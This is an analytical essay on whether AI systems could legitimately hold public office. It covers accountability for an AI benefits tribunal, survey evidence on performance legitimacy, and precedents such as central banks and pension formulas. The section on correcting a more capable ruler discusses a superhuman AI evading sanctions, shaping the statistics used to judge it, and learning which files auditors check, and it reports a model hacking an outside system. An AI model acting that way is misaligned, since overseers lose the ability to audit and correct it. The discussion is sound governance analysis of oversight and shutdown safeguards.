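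Buying the system from a company creates another problem. *The contractual vacuum* explains that the public authority remains formally responsible for decisions but does not hold the evidence a court would need. Courts can sometimes intervene anyway. The District Court of The Hague held that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because its interference with people's lives was not transparent or foreseeable enough.

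To defeat the argument from capture, the government would have to keep the records itself and test every version of the system before use. An independent auditor could also run a random sample of appeals through another supplier's system and investigate any large differences. With these safeguards, a machine might be harder to capture than a tribunal, because auditors could rerun the same appeal with one detail changed, which they cannot do with a human judge.

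### The four parts of accountability

*Follow the Norm* (2026) takes a widely used definition of accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens: a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment. In everyday use, the word covers answering for a decision, being sanctioned, being removed and bearing blame. A machine might provide some of these with the help of a human principal, a person on whose behalf it acts and who is responsible for its use. For benefit appeals, the principal could be a chief adjudicator whom the minister appoints and can dismiss.

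The chief adjudicator could answer for the system as a whole. According to *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026), elected officials in ancient Athens had to justify themselves before a public assembly ten times a year and win a vote of confidence. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes a similar duty for people who direct AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). These people must explain and justify the agenda they set, and they can be blamed only if they can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

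Answering to a single claimant is harder. The adjudicator, or someone on the adjudicator's staff, would have to reopen the file and reach an independent view, which might be possible for a few hundred disputed cases but not for all of them. There is also little evidence on how well people can answer for AI agents. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) warns that findings about chatbots, whose every output a person can review, do not apply to agents that take many steps without review. None of the papers it examined was a study of such agents.

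Sanctions make little sense for a machine. *No One to Blame* (2026) argues that accountability is incomplete when its target cannot understand or experience consequences. But one purpose of sanctions is to improve future conduct, and engineers can do that by retraining the machine. The humans in charge still need incentives. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which reviews British and European rules on AI in public services, finds that breaking the rules at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions can lead to disciplinary action. EU law provides for fines, though member states decide how far these apply to their own public authorities.

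The British penalties apply to breaches of particular duties, so a wrong AI output does not automatically trigger them. Human judges rarely suffer for honest mistakes either. Many claimants would probably care more about getting their money back than about punishment, and the state can compensate them whether a human or an AI made the decision.

Removal is simpler, at least in principle, because a machine has no tenure or pension. The EU's AI Act already requires organizations to suspend a system under certain risk conditions. Dismissing the chief adjudicator would achieve little if the next one kept the same system, so someone must have the power to remove both. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* adds that people can effectively withdraw their authorization only if that authorization is public. Claimants would therefore have to know that a machine was deciding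 their appeals, and on whose authority.

Blame is the hardest part to supply. The chief adjudicator would deserve it for installing an untested system or ignoring complaints, but hardly for an error that no reasonable test could have revealed. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data* cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's warning that responsibility gets lost among the many people who build a computer system, and that people then blame the computer. An adjudicator could agree in advance to take responsibility for every error, as ministers sometimes resign over failures they did not cause. The public could then hold the adjudicator responsible, even for errors that were not the adjudicator's fault.

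A machine with a human principal could therefore be removed, and the arrangement could give people much of what they want from answering and sanctions, and some of what they want from blame. But it requires only one accountable human at the top, not hundreds of human tribunal members. If the chief adjudicator defends whatever the machine decides, the accountability requirement keeps a human in office while the machine makes the decisions, which is substantive erosion.

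### Correcting a more capable ruler

The safeguards so far assume that people can tell when the machine is wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) argues that all theories of government share this assumption without stating it, because they take rulers and ruled to have roughly comparable minds. When minds are comparable, a strong check can make up for a weak one. A central bank can be secretive and still be accountable, because legislators can question and replace its governors. But if the ruler is far more capable than its overseers, the checks fail together. The overseers cannot judge its explanations or its performance, and it may be able to evade their sanctions.

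Rost distinguishes incomprehensibility from ordinary opacity. Better tools might reveal how an opaque system works, but no human could follow an incomprehensible system's reasoning even with full access to it. People might still trust such a ruler because of its results, as they trust a doctor whose patients recover. Rost replies that a vastly superior ruler could change the conditions we would compare it against and influence the statistics by which we judged it. It might also be the only one able to tell whether those statistics measured what people care about.

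Rost considers the objection that this conclusion was built in, since standards from democratic theory will count against a ruler defined as superhuman. Rost replies that the same standards produce mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards can be used to distinguish between institutions, but the result for the superhuman ruler still follows largely from the size of the gap that Rost assumes. The practical question is which offices would involve such a gap. Auditors can check a benefit decision against the file no matter how clever the system is, but they may have no way to check an economic strategy meant to pay off over fifty years. Even in benefit appeals, a very capable general-purpose system might learn to recognize which files the auditors were likely to check.

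The ability to correct or remove a machine therefore has to work in practice. Rost says that using an override must not require abilities that the overseers lack. A government could turn off its AI tribunal for two weeks every year and have humans hear the appeals, which would test the shutdown process and maintain the humans' skills. Technical barriers alone may not be enough. In August 2026, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system after a testing company's misconfiguration, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). By then, US lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

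### When results stop mattering

All these grounds could weaken as machines and institutions improve. To tell which objections would survive, Susskind asks what work would remain for humans if machines could do every economically useful task better. He distinguishes preference limits on automation from moral limits. A preference limit exists where people simply like a human to do something, as with chess, which is still popular although computers easily beat the best players. If people believe that a human *ought* to do the task, the limit is moral.

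Susskind tests a moral limit on the use of machines by asking whether the argument for it depends on outcomes. If the argument gives outcomes any weight, some level of machine performance must be good enough to override it. Only an argument that ignores outcomes is robust, and Susskind expects even its supporters to find it harder to maintain as machines improve. Limits based on preference are weaker still, because tastes change and few people would insist on a human doctor no matter how much better machines became.

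The test can be put in a simple form. Let *A* be the machine's advantage in results, and let *V* be the value placed on having a human decide, measured in the same units. The human-office requirement survives while

*A* < *V*.

If *V* outranks all results, the requirement survives no matter how large *A* becomes. The instrumental grounds all belong in *A* because they concern how well the system works, and only preferences and intrinsic reasons belong in *V*. The formula roughly predicts what people will accept if *V* is the value they actually place on having a human decide, and indicates what they should accept if *V* is the value they ought to place on it.

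### An example with benefit appeals

In this invented example, human tribunals decide 10% of benefit appeals wrongly and an AI system decides 4% wrongly. The AI system therefore avoids 6 errors per 100 appeals, so *A* is 6. If citizens would tolerate at most 3 extra errors per 100 appeals to keep human judges, *V* is 3 and the requirement erodes. If they would tolerate 8, *V* is 8 and the requirement survives.

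Now suppose that the AI system also has a 1% chance each year of a failure that nobody can correct, a risk that human tribunals don't have. The failure would corrupt the records so badly that 500,000 people would permanently lose benefits they were owed. If each loss counts as one error, this risk adds an expected 5,000 errors a year (1% of 500,000), or 5 per 100 appeals. That reduces the AI system's advantage from 6 errors per 100 appeals to 1. Citizens who valued human judges at 3 errors per 100 appeals should now keep them, even though the AI system still makes fewer errors on average.

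The answer changes again if the government has backups that let it restore 90% of the lost benefits. The expected harm would fall to 0.5 errors per 100 appeals, the machine's advantage would be 5.5, and the requirement would no longer hold. In this example, being able to correct a failure matters more than improving accuracy further, since even eliminating the machine's ordinary errors would add only 4 points to its advantage.

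A good record would take a long time to settle the matter. Without backups, the two options are equal when the yearly risk of failure is 0.6%. A system with a 1% risk would still have about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without a failure. It would take roughly 500 years without a failure to be 95% confident that the risk was below 0.6%. Running the system in fifty countries would shorten the wait to ten years only if failures in different countries were independent, which is unlikely if they all use the same model.

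## Whether good results can replace democratic authorization

Both machines imagined so far had some democratic authorization. Voters chose the magistrate in a referendum, and a minister answered for the benefits system. A state could also install a machine without such authorization and rely on its record to win people over. Some human governments seem to have gained acceptance in roughly this way. The Chinese Communist Party has never risked its rule in a competitive national election, yet about nine in ten Chinese citizens tell survey researchers that they support it. If a party can win support through good results, perhaps a machine could too.

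### What performance legitimacy is

Performance legitimacy is the perceived legitimacy a government earns through results, such as growth, order or services. *The shadow of social desirability bias* (Li, Lü and colleagues, 2026) describes it in the Chinese case as the idea that citizens trust the government because its policies have improved their lives.

Output legitimacy depends on whether a government solves problems. Performance legitimacy also requires people to notice its success and conclude that the government has a right to rule. According to Engel, this may not happen because the public often fails to notice good or bad government, and because most solutions favor one group over another, so even a real success can leave many people resentful. An AI tribunal that halved the number of wrong benefit decisions would gain no performance legitimacy if nobody heard about it.

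Obedience alone does not show that people consider a government legitimate. A driver may pay a fine only to avoid a larger one, without accepting anyone's right to impose it. Legitimacy also differs from approval of a particular leader, since voters who dislike a prime minister usually still think the prime minister is entitled to govern until the next election. Most surveys ask whether people trust, support or are satisfied with their government. These are imperfect measures of legitimacy, because someone can trust a government to build good railways without thinking that it has a right to rule.

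The argument for an unelected machine therefore needs more than high approval ratings. It requires that people accept their rulers as rightful because of the results, and that the results would be enough without the rulers' other advantages, such as a national history or being human.

### Evidence that results win support

People in China report very high trust in government. *Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2023) reports that in the 2015 Asian Barometer survey, 87% of respondents had "a great deal" or "quite a lot" of trust in the national government, and 64% did in local government. In the 2018 World Values Survey, the national figure was 95%. A Harvard team that interviewed more than 31,000 people between 2003 and 2016 found rising satisfaction, although The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* warns that the figures may not reflect performance.

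During those years, the Chinese government extended health insurance and pensions, especially in the countryside, and in 2006 it abolished tuition and fees for compulsory schooling. Several studies that Li and colleagues review link these programs to greater trust in government. Others find little effect on trust in local officials, apparently because citizens credit the central government.

Singapore is the other standard example. One party has governed it since 1959, its leaders often defend the system by citing its achievements, and its citizens report high trust in government. But Singapore holds regular elections that opposition parties contest, so results are not the government's only claim to authority.

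Comparisons between countries somewhat support the same idea. The political scientist Bo Rothstein argues that people's acceptance of a government depends more on how impartially and honestly it uses power than on whether they could vote for it. Bruce Gilley, who compared 72 countries, found that good governance, democratic rights and gains in welfare were among the best predictors of legitimacy. This suggests that results add to democratic authorization, not that they can replace it. The causation may also run partly the other way, since a government that people already accept can more easily collect taxes and run good services.

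Rothstein's argument may be the more encouraging for advocates of machine officeholders, because a machine that applied the same rules to everyone might rate well on impartiality.

### Whether people in autocracies answer freely

Citizens of a repressive state may be afraid to criticize it to a survey interviewer. The economist Timur Kuran called this "preference falsification". To get around it, researchers often use list experiments, which let people express an opinion without revealing it to the interviewer.

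*Is Putin’s popularity (still) real?* (2023) describes a list experiment that Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues ran in Russia in January 2015. They randomly assigned respondents to see either the names of three politicians or the same three plus Vladimir Putin. Respondents said how many of the politicians they supported, but not which ones. The average was 1.11 in the first group and 1.92 in the second. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% of respondents supported Putin. When asked directly, 86% said they did, which suggests that few Russians were hiding their views.

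The gap looks much larger in China. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Carter, Carter and Schick, 2024) reports two online surveys of about 2,000 people each, run in 2020. Asked directly, around 90% of respondents supported the party and its leadership. In the list experiments, support was between 50% and 70%, and the average gap was 28.5 percentage points. An earlier analysis of 21 studies found an average gap of 14 points across authoritarian regimes. Nearly 40% of the Chinese respondents indicated through the lists that fear kept them from protesting, but only 8% of those who openly ruled out protest gave fear as their reason.

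Carter and colleagues regard even their lower figures as an upper limit, because some respondents may have suspected that the authorities were watching online. But list experiments can also underestimate support. Frye and colleagues tested the method on people whom Russians had no obvious reason to fear criticizing, such as the late Cuban leader Fidel Castro. In March 2021, 56% of respondents said they supported Castro when asked directly, compared with an estimate of 34% from the list experiment. People seem to undercount when a list is longer, which makes anyone added to it look less popular. Frye and colleagues concluded that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested.

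| Survey question | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| China 2018: trust in central government (Nicholson and Huang) | 90% | 77% |
| China 2018: trust in local government (Nicholson and Huang) | 72% | 67% |
| China 2020: support for Xi Jinping's leadership (Carter and colleagues) | about 95% | 65–70% |
| China 2020: China's system of government is the best (Carter and colleagues) | 85–89% | just over 50% |
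| Russia, June 2022: support for Putin (Frye and colleagues) | 84% | 63% |
| Russia, March 2021: support for Castro (Frye and colleagues) | 56% | 34% |

If Chinese respondents undercounted as much as the Russians did for Castro, that would explain 22 of the 28.5 points. The estimates are also imprecise. Trust in China's central government is estimated at 77%, with a margin of error that runs from 56% to 97%. It seems likely that most Chinese citizens support their central government, though probably fewer than nine in ten.

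Other checks give mixed results. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) looks for fear by comparing how often people decline to answer questions about the regime with how often they decline to answer harmless political questions. It also mentions experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers after hearing that the Communist Party was connected to the survey. *In Government We Trust*, by Huang, Intawan and Nicholson, used a test of automatic associations and found that the Chinese public intuitively trusts the government. But this trust was unrelated to what people said in surveys, and it was higher among educated and urban people, which the researchers attribute to early political socialization. If they are right, some of the trust comes from upbringing rather than results.

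Performance legitimacy also depends on why people support the government, and the evidence on this is weaker. If the people who gained most from the new pensions were also the most inclined to flatter the government in surveys, pensions would seem to produce trust even if they did not. Li and colleagues tested for this kind of error with two national surveys. The 2014 survey asked directly about trust in local officials, while the 2015 survey measured it indirectly with a list experiment. Expanded social welfare was associated with greater trust in the 2014 survey, but the association disappeared or even reversed in the 2015 survey. The results for the central government were similar.

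This is a serious problem for the standard account of China. Undercounting would make trust look lower overall, but would not obviously remove the link between welfare and trust. However, the comparison is between two different surveys, and list experiments are imprecise enough to miss a modest link.

### When results fail

Support that depends on good results can disappear when the results worsen. Suharto governed Indonesia for three decades and justified his rule by its economic growth, but he resigned in May 1998, less than a year after the Asian financial crisis began. Recessions bring down elected governments too, but voters can replace those governments and keep the political system. When a ruler's only claim to power is success, a failure counts against the whole system.

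The same would apply to a machine that held office only because of its record. After a bad year, engineers could install a better model, but the new model would have no record, so whoever chose it would need some other source of authority.

A leader's approval also depends on many things besides public services and economic growth. Putin's approval rating fell from 86% in January 2015 to 63% in November 2020, then reached 84% in June 2022, four months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The recovery most likely reflected a surge of wartime patriotism rather than good administration.

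Even people who trust a government may not want to give it unlimited power. Nicholson and Huang ran their survey in 2018, just after China abolished its presidential term limit. Among respondents who took a side when asked directly, 60% said they supported the change, but the estimate from the list experiment was only 37%. The margin of error extends slightly above 50%, so a narrow majority may have been in favor, but support was apparently well below trust in the central government. Similarly, people might be content with a machine's decisions and still object to making its appointment permanent.

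Most autocracies also hold elections of some kind. Russians vote for their president. Chinese citizens vote directly for local congresses, which choose the members of higher ones, and the national congress formally elects the president. These rulers may hold elections because they doubt that results alone would justify their power, but elections can also help them reward allies, gauge discontent and make the opposition look weak. Holding elections therefore doesn't prove that they have this doubt. But because most autocracies hold them, the surveys rarely show what results can achieve without any claim to popular authorization. The Gulf monarchies come closer to relying on results alone, but they also appeal to dynasty and religion.

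### Separating choice from results in the laboratory

Researchers can run experiments that vary whether people have a say while holding other things constant. The most direct attempt to do this is the tax experiment described earlier, in which participants could pay for influence over who received their taxes. Engel, Mittone and Morreale (2023), in *Outcomes or participation?*, recruited 98 people in the Italian city of Trento, mostly students. Each could earn 100 units and was supposed to pay 30 in tax, but there were no audits or penalties. The ten possible recipients included popular ones, such as the Red Cross and a local hospital, and unpopular ones, such as the army and the tax police.

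When chance decided who got the money, participants paid an average of 4.3 units. They paid 8.2 when everything went to the recipient with the most support, and 11.5 when recipients shared the money in proportion to their support. They were also willing to give up 4 to 5 units of their earnings to avoid the random draw.

Participants' expectations are evidence that they wanted a say mainly to steer the money. The experimenters had asked them which three recipients they thought would be most popular. The amount a participant offered for a say rose by about 1.4 units for each of those three that the participant also found acceptable. A participant who accepted none of them would have offered about 1 unit, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

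In a pilot study, the money went by default to the Red Cross, the most popular recipient in an earlier survey. Engel and colleagues report that this attractive default masked the effects of having a say, so they replaced it with a random draw. Having a say seemed to make less difference when people were already getting what they wanted. An unelected machine that reliably did what most people wanted would be in a similar position to the Red Cross default.

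Engel and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a say has some value of its own. They point out that its effect on tax payments stayed exactly the same after controlling for whether participants liked the expected winners. But this check could hardly have come out any other way, because every participant made a decision under all four arrangements and had the same expectations in each. In a more informative calculation, they predict that someone who found none of the ten recipients acceptable would still pay 4 to 5 units more with a say than without one. This involves some extrapolation, because almost everyone accepted the Red Cross or the hospital.

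Earlier studies they review also disagree. In one, participants learned that a sum of money would go either to one of them by raffle or to a charity. Telling them they had a say did not make the decision more acceptable, and only their preferences about the outcome mattered. But when school classes had to choose between spending money on themselves and giving it away, pupils rated the procedure fairest when everyone took part directly.

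A different experiment gives stronger evidence that choosing a rule changes how people behave under it. In *Institutions and Behavior*, Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010) had 276 students at Brown University play a game in pairs. If both players cooperated, each got 50 points, and if both refused, each got 40. A player who refused while the other cooperated got 60 and left the other with 10. Refusing therefore always earned a player more points, and by the tenth round only 7% of players cooperated.

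The students then voted, in groups of four, on a fine that would cut the 60 points to 48. A computer decided at random whether to count a group's votes and, if it didn't, whether to impose the fine. The researchers could therefore compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same rule, but differed in whether their group or the computer had chosen it. Among students who had voted for the fine, 82% cooperated in the next round if their group had chosen it, but only 58% if the computer had imposed it. Among those who had voted against it, the figures were 41% and 42%.

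### How both results can be true

The Trento experiment mainly examined why people want a say, while the Brown experiment measured what a vote does once it has taken place. Someone might want a vote only to get a good rule and still follow the rule more faithfully because the group chose it.

The payoffs in the Brown experiment suggest why this could happen. Even with the fine, a player stood to earn more by cooperating only if they were about 94% sure that the other would cooperate too. A shared decision may have given players that confidence. Learning how many people favored the fine doesn't seem to explain the effect by itself, because telling groups how the majority had voted made no difference when the computer overrode their vote.

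Expectations about others could also explain why a vote does not always help. Dal Bó, Foster and Kamei (2019), in *The Democracy Effect*, had 216 students at the University of York add up numbers for either a flat fee or 25 pence per correct answer. Some groups voted on the payment scheme, and a computer chose for the rest. No student's pay depended on anyone else's work. Students paid per correct answer solved an average of 41 problems when the computer had chosen that scheme and about 3.5 more when their group had voted for it, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. A small effect may have gone undetected. Still, the result fits the idea that a vote matters most when people need to rely on one another.

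If that is right, democratic authorization is valuable partly because it improves results. Water rationing depends on what other people do, since few people will save water if they expect their neighbors to waste it, whereas a machine's ruling on one person's pension does not. A rationing plan might work worse if a machine imposed it than if voters had adopted the same plan, so the machine's plan would have to be better by enough to make up the difference. Voters could also adopt a plan that a machine had written, or elect the machine itself. The experiment supports letting people choose, but it gives no reason to require that they choose a human officeholder.

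Having a say also did less for the losing side. The vote at Brown had no immediate effect on students who had opposed the fine, and in Trento having a say did not make up for disliking the projects. Field studies raise similar doubts. *Participation, legitimacy and fiscal capacity in weak states* reports that giving people a say in a public budget durably raised perceived legitimacy but did not raise tax compliance overall. Compliance rose among supporters of the governing party and fell among others. IGC, an economic research center, reports that in Sierra Leone both supporters and opponents of the mayor's party thought better of the government after taking part. Their views of the city council's honesty and efficiency improved most after they saw the promised services arrive.

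### Good decisions without taking part

Many people may not want much say in government. In *Stealth Democracy* (2002), John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse argued that most Americans would rather not be more involved in politics. They want decision-makers who do not stand to gain from their decisions, and the ability to step in when something goes badly wrong. Hibbing and Theiss-Morse compared this to a stealth aircraft, which is there when needed but otherwise out of sight. Partly for this reason, people may be comfortable leaving interest rates to an unelected central bank.

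On this account, a machine might be more acceptable than a politician if citizens also trusted the people behind it and could remove it. Not everyone agrees with the diagnosis. Engel and colleagues cite a later survey, by Michael Neblo and others, in which people expressed strong interest in political deliberation, although the researchers did not ask them to weigh this against better results. People who avoid politics because they think it is rigged might take part if they thought it was fair.

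### What this implies for an unelected machine

An unelected machine would probably be most acceptable in an office where most people agree on what they want, can see whether they are getting it, and can remove the machine if they are not. Deciding benefit appeals comes fairly close to meeting these conditions. Deciding who should pay for pensions does not, because people who lose money under the machine's plan may not consider it a good result. A good record is a poor substitute for a vote in that kind of office, although a vote does not win over everyone who loses either.

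Applying these findings to machines is an extrapolation, because every government in the studies was human. Chinese citizens who trust their leaders may do so partly because they share a nationality and history with them, or because they believe the leaders will have to live with the consequences of their decisions. Engel notes that people have thousands of years of experience dealing with human decision-makers but have not yet developed comparable social practices around language models. People might therefore demand a much better record from a machine than from a human, or they might demand less because they do not suspect it of greed.

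The laboratory experiments at Trento and Brown also leave a gap, because they compared voting only with chance. Neither included an unelected authority that had considered the options and chosen well, which is what advocates of machine officeholders have in mind. A more direct test would have a vote, a human expert and a machine each choose the same rule, tell participants which of them had chosen it, and compare how many obeyed.

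## Independent agencies and automatic formulas

Democracies already leave some important decisions to unelected officials, such as the central bankers who set interest rates. A few decisions don't need anyone to make them, because a statute sets a formula. In the United States, one formula adjusts pensions every year and another divides the seats in the House of Representatives among the states. These arrangements have lasted for decades, which makes them the closest precedents for a machine holding public office.

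### Why democracies appoint experts

Paul Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, calls an agency independent only if neither the elected executive nor the legislature can influence its daily decisions. Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, looks for three features: the agency controls its own policy tools, its leaders have job security, and it does not have to ask for a new budget every year. The US Federal Reserve (the Fed) meets this definition. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, does not, because Congress votes on its budget every year.

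Tucker thinks expertise, the obvious reason for independent agencies, doesn't justify giving them the decision. In his view, experts are necessary, but they could publish their advice and let a minister decide. The same objection applies to putting a machine in office because it knows more.

A better reason is credible commitment. Suppose a government promises to keep inflation at 2%, and unions and employers agree on wages accordingly. Just before an election, the government could cut interest rates, which would create jobs for a while and push up prices later. Unions that expect this will not believe the promise and will demand higher wages from the start, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs. A central banker who never faces an election, and whose reputation depends on meeting the target, has less reason to break the promise.

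American politicians understood this long before economists had a theory of it. As Chief Justice John Roberts recounts in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Continental Congress printed so much money to pay for the Revolutionary War that its currency became almost worthless. It then decided to "tie its own hands" by setting up a bank whose directors answered only to private shareholders.

The economist Larry Summers told Tucker in 2017 that the argument for central bank independence loses its force when the main problem is too little inflation. He added that central banks' work had moved closer to matters that elected politicians normally decide, such as who gets credit. Tucker replied that politicians would have struggled to provide the stimulus that economies needed after 2008, because low interest rates angered savers, who tend to vote. The high inflation that began in 2021 weakened Summers's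 first point but not his second.

### Tucker's conditions for legitimate delegation

Politicians find it hard to keep promises in almost every area of policy. In an essay for The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, Tucker warns that if this were enough to justify independence, governments could hand nearly everything to agencies like the Fed. Tucker therefore adds further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints in full. A legislature should delegate to an independent agency only after wide public debate, and only if:

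1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. politicians would have trouble committing credibly to a settled policy;
4. there is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or values, or shift political power significantly;
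6. the legislature can oversee both the agency's performance and the system as a whole;
7. society can give officials enough esteem to make them want to stick to the goal.

The fifth condition excludes taxes and social security. The second excludes much of environmental policy, on which the public is deeply divided, but not financial stability, since hardly anyone wants more financial crises. Tucker also thinks Congress went too far in creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which at the time had a single director and vague, conflicting objectives.

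Other rules concern how an agency should work. A committee whose members have equal votes should make the agency's decisions, partly because open disagreement helps the public follow the debate. The agency should publish the principles that guide its discretion. The statute should specify any power politicians have to override it. In a disaster, the agency should consult elected representatives before using its legal powers in ways nobody had imagined.

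These rules matter because voters cannot dismiss central bankers. Tucker fears that failures by such officials will slowly erode trust in the whole system of government. He is particularly worried about bank supervision, because supervisors say they cannot publish what they know about a bank's condition, so outsiders can judge their work only after a bank has failed. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it incompatible with democratic values.

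Tucker proposes these conditions as a political norm, and many agencies do not meet them. For example, the Federal Communications Commission must serve "the public convenience, interest, or necessity", which could mean almost anything. The public has long put up with such agencies, so it may tolerate more than Tucker's conditions allow.

### Whether people want experts to decide

Surveys suggest that many people like the idea of government by experts. According to European Values Survey figures that LSE (2016) published, 83% of Poles and 84% of Romanians viewed it favorably in 2015. In Cyprus, the share rose from less than 30% in 2008 to about 54%. More than half of Americans called it a fairly or very good way to make political decisions.

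*People Haven't Had Enough of Experts* (Bertsou and Caramani, 2020) found that technocratic attitudes were widespread in nine European democracies and distinct from populist ones, although the two overlap in important ways. Part of the overlap is probably a shared distrust of party politicians. The title is a reply to the British politician Michael Gove, who claimed before the 2016 Brexit referendum that people had "had enough of experts".

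Such answers do not show that people would give up elections, because someone can rate government by experts as good and democracy as better. Respondents may also have different experts in mind, as LSE points out. One may imagine a central banker and another a doctor running the health ministry. The answers also show little about whether people would accept machines in office. People who like experts because experts have no party to please might accept an AI system for the same reason, but people who trust a profession's training and ethics might not.

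### Who can fire the experts

Experts at an agency have little independence if a politician can dismiss them whenever they disagree. In the United States, this issue reached the Supreme Court after President Donald Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. The statute allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump alleged none of these and said that Slaughter's service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

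On June 29, 2026, six of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter*. They overruled a 1935 decision that had protected FTC commissioners from being fired without cause, and on which Congress had relied in creating other independent agencies. Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one elected President, and that FTC commissioners use that power when they issue binding rules, penalize companies and sue on the government's behalf. In his view, the President can answer to the public for their actions only if he can fire them at will.

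The Court relied on James Madison's "chain of dependence", which runs from the lowest official up to the President, and from the President to the community. This resembles the German chain of legitimation, although the German doctrine emphasizes appointment and the American one dismissal. The majority also doubted that protecting an agency from the President produces neutral expertise, and thought it often just makes the agency more dependent on Congress.

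According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the President can probably now remove members of dozens of commissions at will. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, said the ruling unsettled more than a century of practice and asked why monetary policy alone should be exempt.

The exemption came from *Trump v. Cook*, which the Court decided on the same day by five votes to four. In August 2025, Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud in 2021, before joining the Fed. The law lets a President remove governors only "for cause", and the Court upheld that protection because the early national banks had also been independent of the President. It let Cook stay in office during her lawsuit because Trump had not given her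 proper notice of the charges and a chance to respond.

The majority worried that if any alleged misstep could justify removal, governors would vote with that threat in mind. It therefore said that "cause" must be substantial, but did not say whether the allegation against Cook would qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) notes that Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who dissented, saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings.

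The White House set up a committee of three Trump appointees to consider the allegation against Cook, and Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports that both sides asked the trial judge on November 6 to put the lawsuit on hold. The administration has scheduled the committee's hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026). Cook has refused to attend, and her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports.

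Both rulings interpret the US Constitution, so they are not evidence of what the public accepts. Even the Fed's independence lasts only as long as elected politicians allow it. Roberts wrote that Congress could let Presidents fire Fed governors at will. In 1832, President Andrew Jackson vetoed a new charter for the Second Bank of the United States, easily won reelection, and ended the bank. But a legislature may find it hard in practice to take powers back. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a President would probably veto any attempt by Congress to shrink the agencies the President now controls.

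### Formulas that decide

A formula leaves officials even less to decide. Until the 1970s, Congress raised Social Security pensions by passing a new law each time, often in an election year. A 1972 law tied pensions to consumer prices, with automatic increases starting in 1975. In *Automatic Government* (1988), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued that politicians give up the chance to take credit for raising pensions in large part because they also want to avoid blame, and a formula spares them unpopular decisions.

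A simple example shows what they give up. Suppose a country pays ten million pensioners $1,500 a month, and its price index rises from 300 to 309 in a year. The law says:

new pension = old pension × (new index ÷ old index)

The new pension is $1,500 × 309 ÷ 300 = $1,545. This costs the state an extra $5.4 billion a year, and nobody has voted on the amount. A government facing an election cannot claim credit for the increase, and a government short of money cannot save by doing nothing. If the government does nothing, the pension keeps its buying power, which would have fallen by about 3% without the formula.

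Congress can still change the law. Delaying the increase by six months would save $2.7 billion, and Congress imposed a six-month delay in 1983. In 1977, it also corrected a flaw in the 1972 law that overcompensated future retirees for inflation.

Government statisticians also have some influence over the pension. If they adopted a method that put inflation at 2.7% a year instead of 3%, the pension would be only $4.50 a month lower in the first year, but about $58 a month lower after ten years.

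Congress turned to a formula for House seats after failing throughout the 1920s to agree on a new distribution. A 1929 law made the process automatic, and since 1941 the law has prescribed the "method of equal proportions". Every state gets one seat. Each further seat goes to the state with the highest value of

*P* ÷ √(*n*(*n* + 1)),

where *P* is the state's population and *n* is the number of seats it already has.

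Suppose two states, with populations of 8.55 million and 1.45 million, share ten seats. After nine seats are assigned, the large state has eight and the small state has one. For the last seat, the large state's value is 8.55 ÷ √72, or about 1.008, and the small state's is 1.45 ÷ √2, or about 1.025, so the small state gets it. An older method divides by the state's current number of seats plus ½. Under that method, the values would be about 1.006 and 0.967, and the large state would get the seat.

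No official chooses which state gets the last House seat, but whoever chooses the method for dividing the seats may in effect decide it. Congress adopted the current method in 1941, which moved one seat from Michigan to Arkansas. Most Democrats supported the change, and Arkansas was safely Democratic. Once the method is law, however, it can leave officials no power to make exceptions. After the 2020 census, New York lost a seat that it would have kept with 89 more residents.

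### What these precedents support

Democracies let unelected central bankers make decisions that affect almost everyone, and they use automatic formulas to settle some matters without a new human decision each time. Both practices count against any general rule that a binding decision must come from an elected person, or from a person at all.

However, neither central banks nor pension formulas are a precedent for a machine that exercises discretion in public office. Central bankers are human, and a pension formula has no discretion. An AI system that only applied a fixed public rule would be close to the pension formula, but that kind of work rarely needs AI. Central banks still have committees partly because simple rules do not work well enough for setting interest rates.

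The case for a machine would be strongest in an office with a similarly narrow task, such as setting interest rates to meet an inflation target that parliament has chosen. The goal would be as clear as it is now, and outside economists could still compare results with the target. But Tucker's seventh condition would need a replacement, because there is no good reason to assume that public esteem would keep a machine loyal to its goal. Testing and the power to switch the machine off would have to do so instead, and a committee of several copies of one model would add little protection.

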